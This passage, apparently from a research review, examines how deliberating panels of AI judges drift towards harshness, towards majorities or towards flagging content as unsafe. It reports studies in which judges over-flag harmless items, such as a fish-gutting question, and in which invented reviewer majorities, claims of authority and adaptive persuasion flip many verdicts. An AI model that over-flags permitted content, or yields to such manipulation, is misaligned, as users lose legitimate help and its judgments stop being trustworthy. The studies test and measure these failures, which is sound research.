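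Missing replies could also distort the averages. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) warn in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that changes after a debate can't be attributed to deliberation without a record of how the software read each reply and handled failures. Song and colleagues excluded calls that still failed after three retries. That is better than entering a made-up score, but if one protocol failed more often on certain texts, its average would cover a slightly different set of texts.

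Even without these problems, the result would apply only to two judges with one pair of roles who always discuss for four rounds. A panel with one strict judge and four neutral ones might behave quite differently.

### Why hiding the scores didn't help

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, a bias called anchoring. If the strict judge's low scores were acting as anchors, hiding them should have reduced the harsh drift. Song and colleagues therefore removed the scores from the messages between the judges and replaced any numbers in the written reasons with a placeholder.

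The pair became even harsher, with their average falling from 2.90 to 2.77 on essays and from 3.83 to 3.67 on summaries, almost exactly what a strict judge gave alone. The gap between the two judges' final scores also more than doubled, from 0.18 to 0.39 on essays and from 0.08 to 0.22 on summaries. The lenient judge still came down a long way on essays, from an average of 3.57 when it worked alone to at most about 2.96.

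The written criticisms were therefore enough to lower the lenient judge's scores. Song and colleagues suggest that the judges had been using the numbers to coordinate. Suppose the strict judge writes that an essay's evidence is thin and its ending abrupt, but gives it a 3. A lenient judge that sees the 3 can infer that these faults are moderate. Without the 3, the same words might seem to justify a 2. The strict judge can't see that its colleague gave a 4, so it has less reason to raise its own score. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The placeholders could also have made the reasons harder to follow.

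### Criticism may carry more weight than praise

Many AI judges respond more strongly to negative information than to positive, even when they work alone. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added cues designed to raise or lower a judge's score. The negative cues lowered GPT-4.1's scores by between 0.35 and 0.58 standard deviations, while the positive ones had almost no effect. The positive cues still did nothing after strict instructions lowered the average score from about 8.5 to 5.5, so a lack of room at the top of the scale can't be the only reason. Score distributions for all seven judges in the study showed the same pattern.

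*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found a similar imbalance in judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. The researchers took cases that a judge had decided correctly and added a claim that the verdict was wrong. On one set of database tasks, claims that the agent had failed flipped 61% of correct pass verdicts, while claims that it had succeeded flipped 34% of correct fail verdicts. Claims of failure also flipped a larger share of verdicts on three other datasets. The pattern reversed on a set of coding tasks with a high pass rate, where claims of failure flipped 21% of verdicts and claims of success flipped 36%. The judges included Claude Opus 4.7, so the imbalance isn't limited to small models.

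Neither study involved deliberation, but both suggest why a strict judge might have more influence when judges deliberate. If a strict judge points to a spelling mistake or an unsupported claim, the other judge can check it more easily than a claim that the essay is good overall. Song and colleagues may have strengthened this advantage by telling both judges to accept only points they could confirm in the text. The reversal on the coding tasks is a reason for caution, though, because it shows that the same kind of judge can be easier to sway towards a pass on some material.

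### Panels without assigned roles

A university course provides scores from a panel of stronger models before and after deliberation. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded 36 students' oral exams out of 20. Each model first graded the transcript independently, then revised its assessment after reading the other two in full, without learning which models had written them.

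| Judge | Average before | Average after | Share of the distance moved towards the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 16.3 | 15.0 | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 32% |
| Claude | 13.0 | 13.9 | 45% |
| All three | 14.3 | 14.3 | – |

The panel's average score hardly changed, because Gemini's score fell by 1.3 points and the other two judges' scores rose by almost exactly enough to cancel this out. But the judges agreed far more often, giving identical scores on 74% of the marking criteria after deliberation, up from 29% before.

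Simple averaging could also explain the size of Gemini's shift, which Ipeirotis and Rizakos take as a sign that the judges were revising their views rather than splitting the difference. Under averaging, the judge furthest from the others moves most. Each judge moved between a third and a half of the way towards the average of the other two, which is roughly what we would expect if they were treating each other's marks as votes. The transcripts do contain specific arguments, and one judge lowered a score after another pointed out something the student had never discussed. We can't tell from the averages alone how much those arguments mattered.

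Stricter judges had no general advantage here. If the two harsher judges had dominated as the strict judge did in the Korean experiment, the panel's average would have fallen well below 14.3. The difference could come from the lack of assigned roles, the stronger models or the task. Gemini remained the most lenient judge, but the gap between its scores and Claude's shrank from 3.25 points to 1.08. The following spring, with a newer version of Gemini and 37 students, the gap shrank from 1.97 to 0.38.

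Differences between judges can be larger than the effect of discussion. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found two models that agreed equally well with human rankings of essays but gave scores that differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000, or about 22% of the scale. The 0.25-point fall beyond the midpoint in Song and colleagues' essays is about 6% of that study's scale. Replacing one member of a panel could therefore change its scores more than letting the members talk.

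Some simulated panels have become slightly more lenient. *AgentReview* (2024) used language models to simulate the peer review of scientific papers, including a discussion between reviewers and authors. The average rating rose from 5.05 to 5.11 in the standard setup, and by 0.04 to 0.14 points in five of the six variations. In the sixth, which had malicious reviewers, it fell from 4.42 to 4.37. The simulated authors may have caused these small rises by defending their papers, whereas an AI panel grading an essay usually hears from nobody on the writer's side.

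*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) looked for group polarization in simulated discussions between agents playing people with opinions, rather than judges. Across 24 configurations, the average rating moved by −0.09 points (standard deviation 0.56), which is small enough to be chance. Individual configurations moved in both directions. One set of discussions, which began with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, showed the opposite of polarization, with the group moving 0.58 points towards the centre of the scale.

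### Can discussion improve scores without moving the average?

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found a clear but modest benefit from discussion. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rated 100 machine-learning conference submissions from 1 to 10, half of which had been accepted for oral presentation and half rejected. The judges then exchanged short messages until they agreed on a rating. The agreed ratings matched the conference's decisions better than the average of the judges' initial ratings did. We can't infer from this which way the ratings moved, because a panel can become more accurate with or without drifting.

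Groups made up of copies of one model gained nothing from talking, so the benefit depended on having different models. This may help explain why Song and colleagues' pairs didn't improve, since they were also copies of one model in the main experiment. But using different models isn't always enough. In *CLIN* (2026), Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude debated the creativity of short Persian literary texts, and their scores showed no clear gain in agreement with human ratings.

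Keeping a panel talking until it agrees may also introduce a bias that wasn't there after the first exchange. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) had models debate whether documents were relevant to a search. When debate went past two rounds, the cases that were still unclear tended to end in a mistaken consensus that the document was irrelevant.

### Does debate make judges more biased?

Discussion could also strengthen judges' biases other than harshness. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested this on 919 pairs of answers, using four models that are now old: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One judge scored both answers in a pair, then a critic whose instructions encouraged it to disagree responded. The first judge could revise its scores over three rounds, and only its final verdict counted.

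The researchers measured each bias by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict and checking how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the order of the answers to test for position bias and lengthened one answer to test for verbosity bias. For bandwagon bias, they added a statement that most people preferred one of the answers. For what they call chain-of-thought bias, they asked the judge to reason through the task before assessing the answers.

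The study also tested a meta-judge, a model that reads several independent judgments and, without debate, either picks the best or writes its own. The table shows how much less often verdicts stayed the same under each design than with a single judge.

| Bias tested | After one round of debate | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Position | −9.4 points | no significant change |
| Verbosity | −8.4 points | −1.1 points |
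| Bandwagon | −4.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Chain-of-thought | −11.1 points | −2.0 points |

*Change in the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.*

Nearly all of the damage came in the first round of debate, and later rounds changed little. Across all four tests, consistency fell by about 8 points with debate and 1.4 with a meta-judge. Meta-judges that read three or four judgments did about as well as a single judge.

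Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their measure can't separate bias from randomness. If arguing with a critic made a judge less predictable, it would change its verdict more often whatever the researchers altered, and consistency did fall on all four tests. Running each debate twice with identical prompts would show how much of the fall was noise. The results also don't show whether debate makes the judge harsher or more lenient, because it was choosing the better of two answers, and a preference for the first answer is neither harsh nor lenient.

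A bias towards harshness could still spread in the same way. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* uses a mathematical model from the physics of collective behaviour to explain how small biases in individual models can grow into a biased group decision. If every judge is slightly inclined to look for faults, reading the others' reasons may strengthen that inclination.

Using a different critic can prevent some of this. Ma and colleagues replaced the usual critic with a model modified so that the order of the answers couldn't affect its judgment. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4o-mini working alone gave the same verdict 79.3% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped. That fell to 66.7% after one round with a copy of itself as the critic. With the modified critic, it was 81.7% after one round and 83.1% after three.

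## Why do AI safety panels lean towards flagging?

When AI judges without assigned roles discussed a quality score, their average barely changed. Judges that decide whether content is unsafe have shifted much more, mostly towards "unsafe". In the main experiment, judges that disagreed with simulated peers were more than four times as likely to switch to "unsafe" as to "safe". But the size of this tendency depends heavily on which models are on the panel, and a study of live debate found shifts in both directions.

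### A panel that flagged everything

Hu and Qu tested six open-weight models, all small or old by the standards of late 2026: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They used 200 items from each of six safety datasets, which included chatbot prompts and replies, online conversations and descriptions of everyday actions.

Each judge gave a solo verdict, then received a message about six other people's answers and judged the item again. All six gave the wrong answer in one condition, gave the right answer in another, and abstained in the control condition. The right-answer condition covered only three of the datasets. Hu and Qu wrote the messages themselves, so the judges never saw each other's verdicts. Because the simulated peers gave no reasons, persuasive arguments can't explain the results.

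| | Average judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| False alarms, silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| False alarms, peers wrongly say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |
| Misses, silent peers | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Misses, peers wrongly say "safe" | 22.1% | 7.7% |

The panel flagged an item when at least four of its six judges did. If five judges flagged every harmless item and the sixth flagged a quarter of them, the judges' average flag rate would be 87.5% and the panel would flag everything, which is close to what happened. When the peers wrongly called harmful items safe, fewer judges went along with them, so at least four usually still voted to flag.

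Six unanimous and mistaken peers are an extreme test, but a single peer also had an effect. When all the peers were silent, the smaller Qwen flagged 6% of the harmless items it had first judged safe. This rose to 29% when one peer said "unsafe" and 91% when six did. For Llama, the figures were 44%, 78% and 100%.

Judges sometimes changed their verdicts without changing their assessment of the harm. Working alone, all six judges labelled a question about gutting a fish as safe. After the peers labelled it unsafe, all six flagged it. Gemma, Mistral and OLMo also raised their severity ratings from 0 to 8 out of 10, but Llama kept its rating at 0.

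### The effect of being asked again

False alarms rose by 20 percentage points before any peer had expressed an opinion, so comparing only the solo and final verdicts would overstate the peers' influence.

Two of the six models, OLMo and Gemma, account for the whole average rise on the datasets we can compare. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested the same models alone, with much the same question, on samples from the datasets Hu and Qu used and one other. We can roughly compare its results with Hu and Qu's counts for three datasets, in which about half the items were harmful. OLMo flagged about 21% of the items when alone and all of them with silent peers. Gemma went from about 62% to 99%. Llama became more lenient, going from about 92% to 77%, and the other three models changed by about 5 points at most. The samples are not identical, so these small changes mean little.

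Small details of the prompt may matter. When Hu and Qu varied the number of peers, Mistral flagged every harmless item it had first judged safe, even when no peer said "unsafe". But their test of different wordings implies that Mistral's false-alarm rate with silent peers was about 22% on one of the same datasets.

The control also leaves it unclear what the judges were responding to, because it combined a second request with the news that six people had declined to answer. A model might treat the second request as a hint that its first answer was wrong, or the abstentions as a sign that the content was sensitive. Adding a condition that only repeated the question would help separate these possibilities.

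Models also change their answers in other tasks when asked again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents disagreed on multiple-choice exam questions. When asked to reflect on these questions without any information about the other agents, they changed 37% of their answers. This figure measures instability rather than drift.

### Are judges really more willing to flag than to clear?

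Hu and Qu took each judge's verdict when its peers were silent and checked whether it changed when the peers asserted the opposite. Judges switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time, but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 16.8% of the time.

These percentages describe different items, but that doesn't explain the gap between them. A judge could switch to "unsafe" only on content it had called safe, which was mostly harmless. It could switch to "safe" only on content it had flagged, which included most of the harmful items, and refusing to clear those was correct. However, we can estimate from the overall error rates that the peers were wrong in roughly 80% of the cases where they said "unsafe" and 60% of those where they said "safe". Judges who followed their peers only when the peers were right would therefore have switched to "safe" more often than to "unsafe".

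The percentages also describe different mixtures of models, which matters more.

| Judge | Switched to "unsafe" | Switched to "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% of 423 | 18.4% of 1,377 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.4% of 663 | 1.6% of 1,126 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% of 24 | 0% of 1,776 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.1% of 861 | 95.6% of 939 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.5% of 733 | 17.2% of 1,067 |
| OLMo 2 7B | no cases | 0% of 1,800 |

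*Cases in which the peers contradicted the judge, counting repeated runs.*

Gemma and OLMo flagged almost everything when their peers were silent, so they had almost no opportunity to switch to "unsafe". They accounted for 44% of the opportunities to switch to "safe" but never switched. Without these two models, the switching rates are about 75% to "unsafe" and 30% to "safe". The gap is still large, but it shrinks from 58 points to 45.

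Among the remaining models, Llama and Mistral flagged much more readily than they cleared. The smaller Qwen followed its peers in either direction, while the larger one usually ignored them but cleared slightly more readily than it flagged. A panel of copies of the smaller Qwen would show almost no asymmetry but would be extremely easy to sway.

Hu and Qu also tested four proprietary OpenAI models on harmless items that the models had first judged safe. The table shows how often each model flagged them after the peers wrongly said "unsafe".

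| Model | Chatbot exchanges (BeaverTails) | Harmless prompts that look dangerous (XSTest) | Everyday actions (Ethics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 78% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12% | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58% | 30% | 12% |

With silent peers, all rates stayed below 10%, so the large re-ask effect in OLMo and Gemma did not appear in these models. The newest of the four was not the most resistant, but each percentage comes from at most 40 items. This test covered only switches to "unsafe", so we can't tell from it whether the proprietary models were more willing to flag than to clear.

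Claims of authority could also push some models towards clearing harmful content, while others didn't move at all.

### Option order and the word "yes"

In Hu and Qu's experiment, "unsafe" was always option (A) and began with "Yes", while "safe" was always option (B) and began with "No". The experiment therefore can't show whether a judge that switched to "unsafe" was inclined to flag content or to choose the letter A, the first option or the word "yes".

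The option labels may well be part of the cause. Hu tested four of the models alone on three datasets with the option letters swapped. In 4 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the swap reversed the direction of error, so that a model that had mainly raised false alarms now mainly missed harmful content, or the other way round. All four reversals involved Gemma or OLMo, the two models whose flagging rose sharply when they were asked again.

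When "unsafe" became option (B), Gemma's false-alarm rate on descriptions of everyday actions fell from 26% to 4%, and its miss rate rose from 6% to 46%. OLMo did the opposite, with false alarms rising from 3% to 73% and misses falling from 80% to 2%. Llama still had more false alarms than misses, but its false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that look dangerous fell from 97% to 33%.

A fixed preference for option (A) can't explain all of this. OLMo seemed to favour (B) when judging alone, but it chose (A) every time under silent peers. Its preference for a letter may depend on the rest of the prompt. Hu and Qu could test this by repeating the experiment with the letters swapped. If OLMo then called everything safe under silent peers, its apparent harshness would be a preference for (A).

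Using several judges doesn't reliably remove this kind of bias. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) studied judges that decide which of two responses is safer. Its best jury was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than individual judges were, but response order and apologies still affected its verdicts.

Separating the effect of a word from the effect of its position takes more than one reversed question. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten frontier models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Huang also varied which answer appeared first. Let $d_Y$ be a model's pull towards "yes" when "yes" appears first, and $d_N$ its pull towards "yes" when "no" appears first. Then

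$$\text{word effect} = \frac{d_Y + d_N}{2}, \qquad \text{position effect} = \frac{d_Y - d_N}{2}$$

A value of 1 is the strongest possible pull towards "yes" or the first option, and −1 is the strongest possible pull the other way. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, $d_Y$ was −0.91. Huang split this into a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21, meaning the model leaned towards "no" and towards whichever answer came last.

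But "yes" and "no" are verdicts as well as words, so Huang repeated the test with neutral labels such as A and B. When not asked to reason, GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no word effect but a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whichever label stood for it. A similar preference could make a safety judge flag more often when asked "Is this unsafe?" than when asked "Is this safe?". Huang used moral dilemmas, so we don't know whether the same models would show this preference when moderating content.

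The direction of such biases isn't predictable in general. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". It also cites *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which found a bias towards "no" in English. With Hu and Qu's prompt, that bias would have made judges more lenient.

Different wording can also change how often a judge flags content without changing the direction of its errors. When Hu paraphrased the moderation instructions, the direction stayed the same in 11 of 12 combinations, but Llama's false-alarm rate on the harmless prompts that look dangerous fell from 97% to 49%. Hu and Qu varied the wording of the peers' message and found large effects with all three versions, so the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. But they never reversed the question to ask whether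 the content was safe.

### Safety training and caution

Safety training is the most obvious explanation for a lean towards flagging. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that has learned to react to any hint of danger might treat another judge's warning as such a hint. It would then flag readily and be slow to withdraw a flag.

Safety training doesn't make every model too quick to flag. In Hu's tests, Llama raised false alarms on 85% of harmless items, but OLMo missed 54% of harmful ones. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini also had more misses than false alarms. Four models built specifically for moderation had false-alarm rates between 4% and 19%, compared with an average of 33% for the general-purpose models. However, two of the four missed at least a third of the harmful content.

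Further training can also reverse a lean. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on another model's reasoning. Its false-alarm rate was 17%, compared with 85% for the ordinary version, while its miss rate rose from 8% to 21%. The two versions also differed in how they answered, because the distilled one reasoned before deciding. To test safety training directly, researchers would need to compare versions of one model that differ only in that training and expose both to the same peers.

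AI judges working alone may also lean towards removing contested content. *The Gray Area* (2026) found that, on Reddit cases that human moderators had disputed, AI models agreed with the moderators' removals more consistently than with their approvals. A panel on such cases might therefore start with a majority for removal, which could grow during discussion even without any special readiness to flag.

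Another possible reason is that the judges are cautious by default. If a judge flags anything with at least a 20% chance of being harmful, a slight warning can be enough to add a flag, while removing one may take much more reassurance. This would reverse the argument about reasonable doubt in criminal juries.

Hu and Qu's instructions described the judge as careful but didn't state a default, so any default would have to come from the model's training or its reading of the question. One of their results also fits this explanation poorly. If judges switched because they were already close to a threshold, borderline items should have been the easiest to change. Yet the peers changed 85.7% of "safe" verdicts on harmless items that the judge had rated 0 for severity, and only 65.0% of those on items it had rated higher. This suggests that many judges were doing something other than weighing a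 small extra risk, but it doesn't rule out a threshold, because the models may have differed in how often they used a rating of 0.

Instructions can certainly make a model more cautious. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models different instructions about when to refuse a request. They used signal detection theory to separate a model's ability to recognise danger from its willingness to refuse:

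$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

Here $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, $F$ is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and $z$ converts a proportion into units of the standard normal distribution. A higher $d'$ means the model is better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and a lower $c$ means it refuses more readily.

The average $c$ was 0.30 when instructions emphasised refusing and 0.55 when they emphasised answering, and it was lower with the refusing instructions in all 13 models. The instructions had smaller and less consistent effects on $d'$. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, lowering $c$ from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise the share of unsafe requests refused from about 74% to 82%, and the share of safe requests refused from about 4% to 7%.

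Deciding whether to refuse a request differs from judging someone else's content, but an instruction to flag when in doubt would probably have a similar effect. As with the burden of proof in juries, the instruction would produce drift only if it made judges more responsive to warnings than to reassurance, or if it influenced their second judgment more than their first. An experimenter could test this by telling half the judges to flag when in doubt and the other half to clear, then comparing how each group responds to the same peers.

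### When safety judges really debate

Simulated peers can't revise or explain their answers, so we also need evidence from models that respond to each other. The most informative study, *Aetheria* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), describes a moderation system in which one debater looks for risks and another looks for innocent explanations. The debaters (both GPT-4o mini) argue for two rounds, each reading the other's arguments, and then an arbiter (GPT-4o) decides.

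The arbiter follows rules that favour leniency. It clears the content if the lenient debater has shown that the context is innocent. Otherwise, it flags the content if the strict debater has identified a concrete violation, and clears it if the case is still ambiguous.

He and colleagues tested the system on 3,274 items with and without the debate. They didn't report how often it flagged content, but we can calculate this from the share of items that were harmful, the share of harmful items it caught and the share of its flags that were correct.

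| Content | Actually harmful | Flagged without debate | Flagged after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 50% | 40% | 49% |
| Images | 49% | 78% | 46% |
| Text with an image | 43% | 67% | 44% |

Debate therefore made the system much more lenient about images and somewhat harsher about text. In all three cases, the share flagged moved close to the share that was actually harmful. The lenient default can't fully explain this, since flagging rose for text. A better explanation is that the arbiter made different mistakes on different material when judging alone, and the debate helped correct them. This kind of correction couldn't appear in Hu and Qu's false-alarm figures, because they come from conditions in which the peers abstained or gave the wrong answer.

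The number of rounds made little difference. In a separate run on text with images, the share flagged fell from 46.5% after one round to 45.3% after three. The third round caused the system to miss slightly more of the harmful content, although He et al. suggest that too much scrutiny might lead to over-refusal.

The debaters' roles didn't always have the expected effect either. Removing the lenient debater raised the share flagged from 44% to 51% for text with images, but lowered it from 46% to 34% for images alone. Adding a lenient debater to reduce false alarms on images could therefore have increased flagging instead.

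Aetheria isn't a panel in which every judge votes. He and colleagues also didn't have the arbiter reconsider its verdict without a debate, so some of the change could have come from the extra analysis rather than the exchange of views. Even so, the fall in flagging on images is the clearest example of a live safety debate that favoured clearing content.

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* is less informative about the direction of drift. Three rounds of argument between its critic and defender raised the final judge's agreement with human labels from 0.57 to 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, but a fourth and fifth round lowered it slightly. The reported scores don't show whether the improvement came from fewer false alarms, fewer misses or both.

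## When AI judges disagree, which side wins?

When judges on a panel disagree, the panel could move towards the larger faction, the model's usual answer, the better argument, or the more extreme position. These possibilities lead to different forecasts. Suppose five copies of one model assess a message, and three clear it while two flag it. If larger factions win, the panel should become more lenient. If the model usually flags such messages and its usual answer wins, the panel should become harsher. The better argument could be on either side. Group polarization, a shift towards a more extreme position, would lower the panel's harm ratings because most judges already lean towards clearing the message.

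Many experiments measure only whether the judges come to agree. Such convergence is compatible with drift in either direction, or with none.

### Larger factions usually win

Carro and colleagues planted true or false beliefs in their judges and built panels in which one side had one more member than the other. In the three-judge panels, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 started with one belief and the third started with the opposite one. The judges read the debate and gave their own verdicts, then shared their main points, replied to each other and decided again.

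In open discussion, 25.1% of minority judges switched sides, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When Carro and colleagues required a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

We should expect a lone judge to switch more often even if it gives no special weight to majorities, because it faces two opponents while each of the others faces only one. If judges copied a colleague at random, the lone judge would switch twice as often as either of the others. In fact, lone judges switched about three times as often as majority judges in open discussion and more than ten times as often under forced consensus. At the observed rates, in 100 panels split two to one, about 25 lone judges would join the majority in open discussion and 16 majority judges would leave it. Under forced consensus, 54 would join and 10 would leave.

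We can therefore forecast that the panel in each case will move towards the verdict most of its judges already hold. As with group polarization, the overall drift then depends on the mix of cases.

However, factions of equal size didn't always have equal influence. In three-judge panels, a lone judge with the true belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief switched to the correct answer only 17.7% of the time. When panels were forced to reach consensus, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% in those with a majority for the true belief, and from 49.0% to 44.0% across all panels. If the two kinds of panel were equally common, those with a majority for the false belief must have stayed at around 5% or 6%, which means discussion corrected hardly any of them.

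Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive, or that judges with false beliefs may commit to them more firmly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, counting how many judges started on each side would not have predicted all of the shift in opinion, much as it doesn't in criminal juries that favour acquittal.

### Consensus, voting and mixed panels

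Voting without discussion gave the best results for panels made up of a single model. Weighting votes by the judges' confidence raised accuracy slightly, from 53.8% to 55.3%, but neither figure was significantly higher than the judges' accuracy before they read the debate. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference under any protocol.

Mixed panels gained from discussion. Carro and colleagues drew the members at random from GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini models. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised the judges' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of Claude, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be chance. The advantage of false beliefs also reversed in the seven-judge mixed panels, where minority judges switched 27.8% of the time when they held the false belief and 11.1% when they held the true one.

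The judges in the mixed panels used different models and had different demographic personas, and either difference could have helped. Carro and colleagues also didn't test voting in mixed panels. A majority vote of seven judges who are each right 58% of the time could well be right more often than that, so a vote might have produced the same gain without discussion.

The human participants benefited from reading the debate but not from discussing it afterwards. Among groups of people, the accuracy of a majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and a confidence-weighted vote rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When people then discussed the case in small groups with a neutral coordinator, their individual accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Humans and AI judges therefore differ mostly in how they respond to debaters. For both, voting combined opinions at least as well as discussion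 did.

### A claimed majority can beat an argument

A judge may yield to a majority because the other judges have given it good reasons, or only because they outnumber it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, helps separate these two causes by challenging judges in different ways. Nine leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged items on safety, toxicity, political even-handedness and whether a person or an AI had written a text. Each judge gave a verdict and then received a scripted challenge to it.

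| First challenge | Two-option verdicts that changed | Scores from 1 to 5 that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% | 5.8% |
| A claim of expert authority | 21.5% | 6.2% |
| A claim that three reviewers disagree | 32.3% | 22.0% |

*A score counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.*

The invented reviewers changed more verdicts than an actual argument did. Judges were much more stable when nobody challenged them. Repeating the question, adding irrelevant text or reversing the order of two arguments changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. The challenges also changed some judges' verdicts much more often than others'. Averaged over all four, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts at the first attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%.

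The researchers chose mostly borderline items, so these rates are higher than an operator would normally see. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, repeated challenges of these four kinds changed 12% to 20% of two-option verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the harder sample.

Arguments became more effective when another model could adapt them to the judge's replies. After ten turns, the adapted arguments had changed 54.5% of two-option verdicts, compared with 43.5% for repeating the claim about the three reviewers. A persistent advocate may therefore have more influence over a panel that deliberates for many rounds than in a short exchange.

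*Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found an even sharper contrast between asking again and challenging. Neutral re-prompting changed none of 200 decisions, but challenges that always opposed the first verdict reversed 49%. Appeals to authority were the most effective, at 74%. When the researchers chose the target verdict without regard to the judge's first answer, appeals to authority reversed only 31.7%. Much of that drop is probably because some challenges now supported the judge's first verdict and so gave no reason to reverse it.

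These results seem to conflict with Shu's, in which asking judges to take another careful look accounted for most of the rise in unanimity. The models, tasks and wording all differed, so an operator can't assume that asking again will have little effect on one panel just because it had little effect on another.

#### Did the judges move towards the truth?

*Jagged Judges* reports that when judges changed their verdicts after a challenge, they usually became less accurate. On items with correct labels, between 56% and 63% of changes after scripted challenges moved away from the label, and 70% did after adaptive persuasion. This doesn't show that false arguments are more persuasive than true ones, because a judge that is right 70% of the time and changes its verdicts at random will also make 70% of its changes in the wrong direction.

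The direction of the changes depended on the answer format. Two-option verdicts changed more often to the harsher answer, such as "unsafe", "toxic" or "AI-generated", under every kind of challenge. Scores from the same models on the same items changed more often towards the lenient end.

The researchers suggest that judges can move a score towards leniency gradually, but must change a two-option verdict all at once. That could explain why lenient changes are easier on a scale, but judges can move a score towards harshness just as gradually. The starting verdicts may also matter, because the researchers report what share of all changes went each way, not how often judges switched from each starting verdict. If the judges had begun by calling most items safe, most of the possible changes would have been towards "unsafe", however willing the judges were to switch.

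*Jagged Judges* also found that verdicts were least stable on items that had divided the nine judges from the start. The size of the initial majority predicted instability better than asking one judge repeatedly did (average correlation of 0.59 versus 0.42). It helps identify which verdicts are likely to change, but not in which direction.

### The pull of the model's own view

If the judges are copies of one model, they share its habits of judgement whatever sides they start on. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these habits decide the outcome. They turned 710 disputed moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 public issues from news articles into yes-or-no questions. They gave each agent some of the facts and a starting side, then let the agents discuss the question for three rounds. Separately, they asked the underlying model for its own answer.

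The final majority usually matched that answer. Wan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 with three communication patterns on both kinds of question, for a total of 18 comparisons. The match rate was between 65% and 76% in 17 of them and 59% in the other.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because some matches would happen by chance. Two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers would match half the time if each were evenly split, and 58% of the time if both were 70% "yes". A match also doesn't prove that the agents ignored the evidence, since the evidence may have supported the answer that the model gave alone. The model's own view probably influences the result, but the panel still reached a different answer in roughly a quarter to a third of cases.

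Wan and colleagues also found that facts disappeared from the discussion. They listed the facts that could change how someone judged each issue, then checked whether any agent still mentioned them. On the news questions, fully connected panels of GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of these facts after three rounds, compared with 19.2% when the agents wrote three rounds without reading each other. In discussion, Gemini lost 35.1% and Qwen 28.3%. An agent could have considered a fact it didn't mention and simply written a shorter answer, but a judge who relies on its colleagues for information won't learn about a fact they leave out.

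Losing facts may give the model's usual answer more influence, because specific details make a case an exception. The facts that survived tended to be more general than those that were lost. In a further test, Wan and colleagues selected moral dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, the panel got 19.2% of them wrong. Some of these errors might have occurred without discussion, because selecting only cases that the model got right the first time leaves more room for its answers to get worse than to improve.

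Mixing models helped only a little. A panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of the important facts on the news questions, compared with an average of 56.2% when each model formed its own fully connected panel.

#### When does the model's view predict drift?

A model's own view predicts which way a panel will drift only if the panel starts from a different view. Suppose a model working alone finds a story's author at fault 30% of the time. If an operator assigns half the judges to argue that the author is at fault, a pull towards the model's own view should make the panel more lenient than it was at the start, but not more lenient than the model working alone. In an ordinary panel with no assigned sides, the solo verdicts already reflect the model's view, so this pull gives little reason to expect drift.

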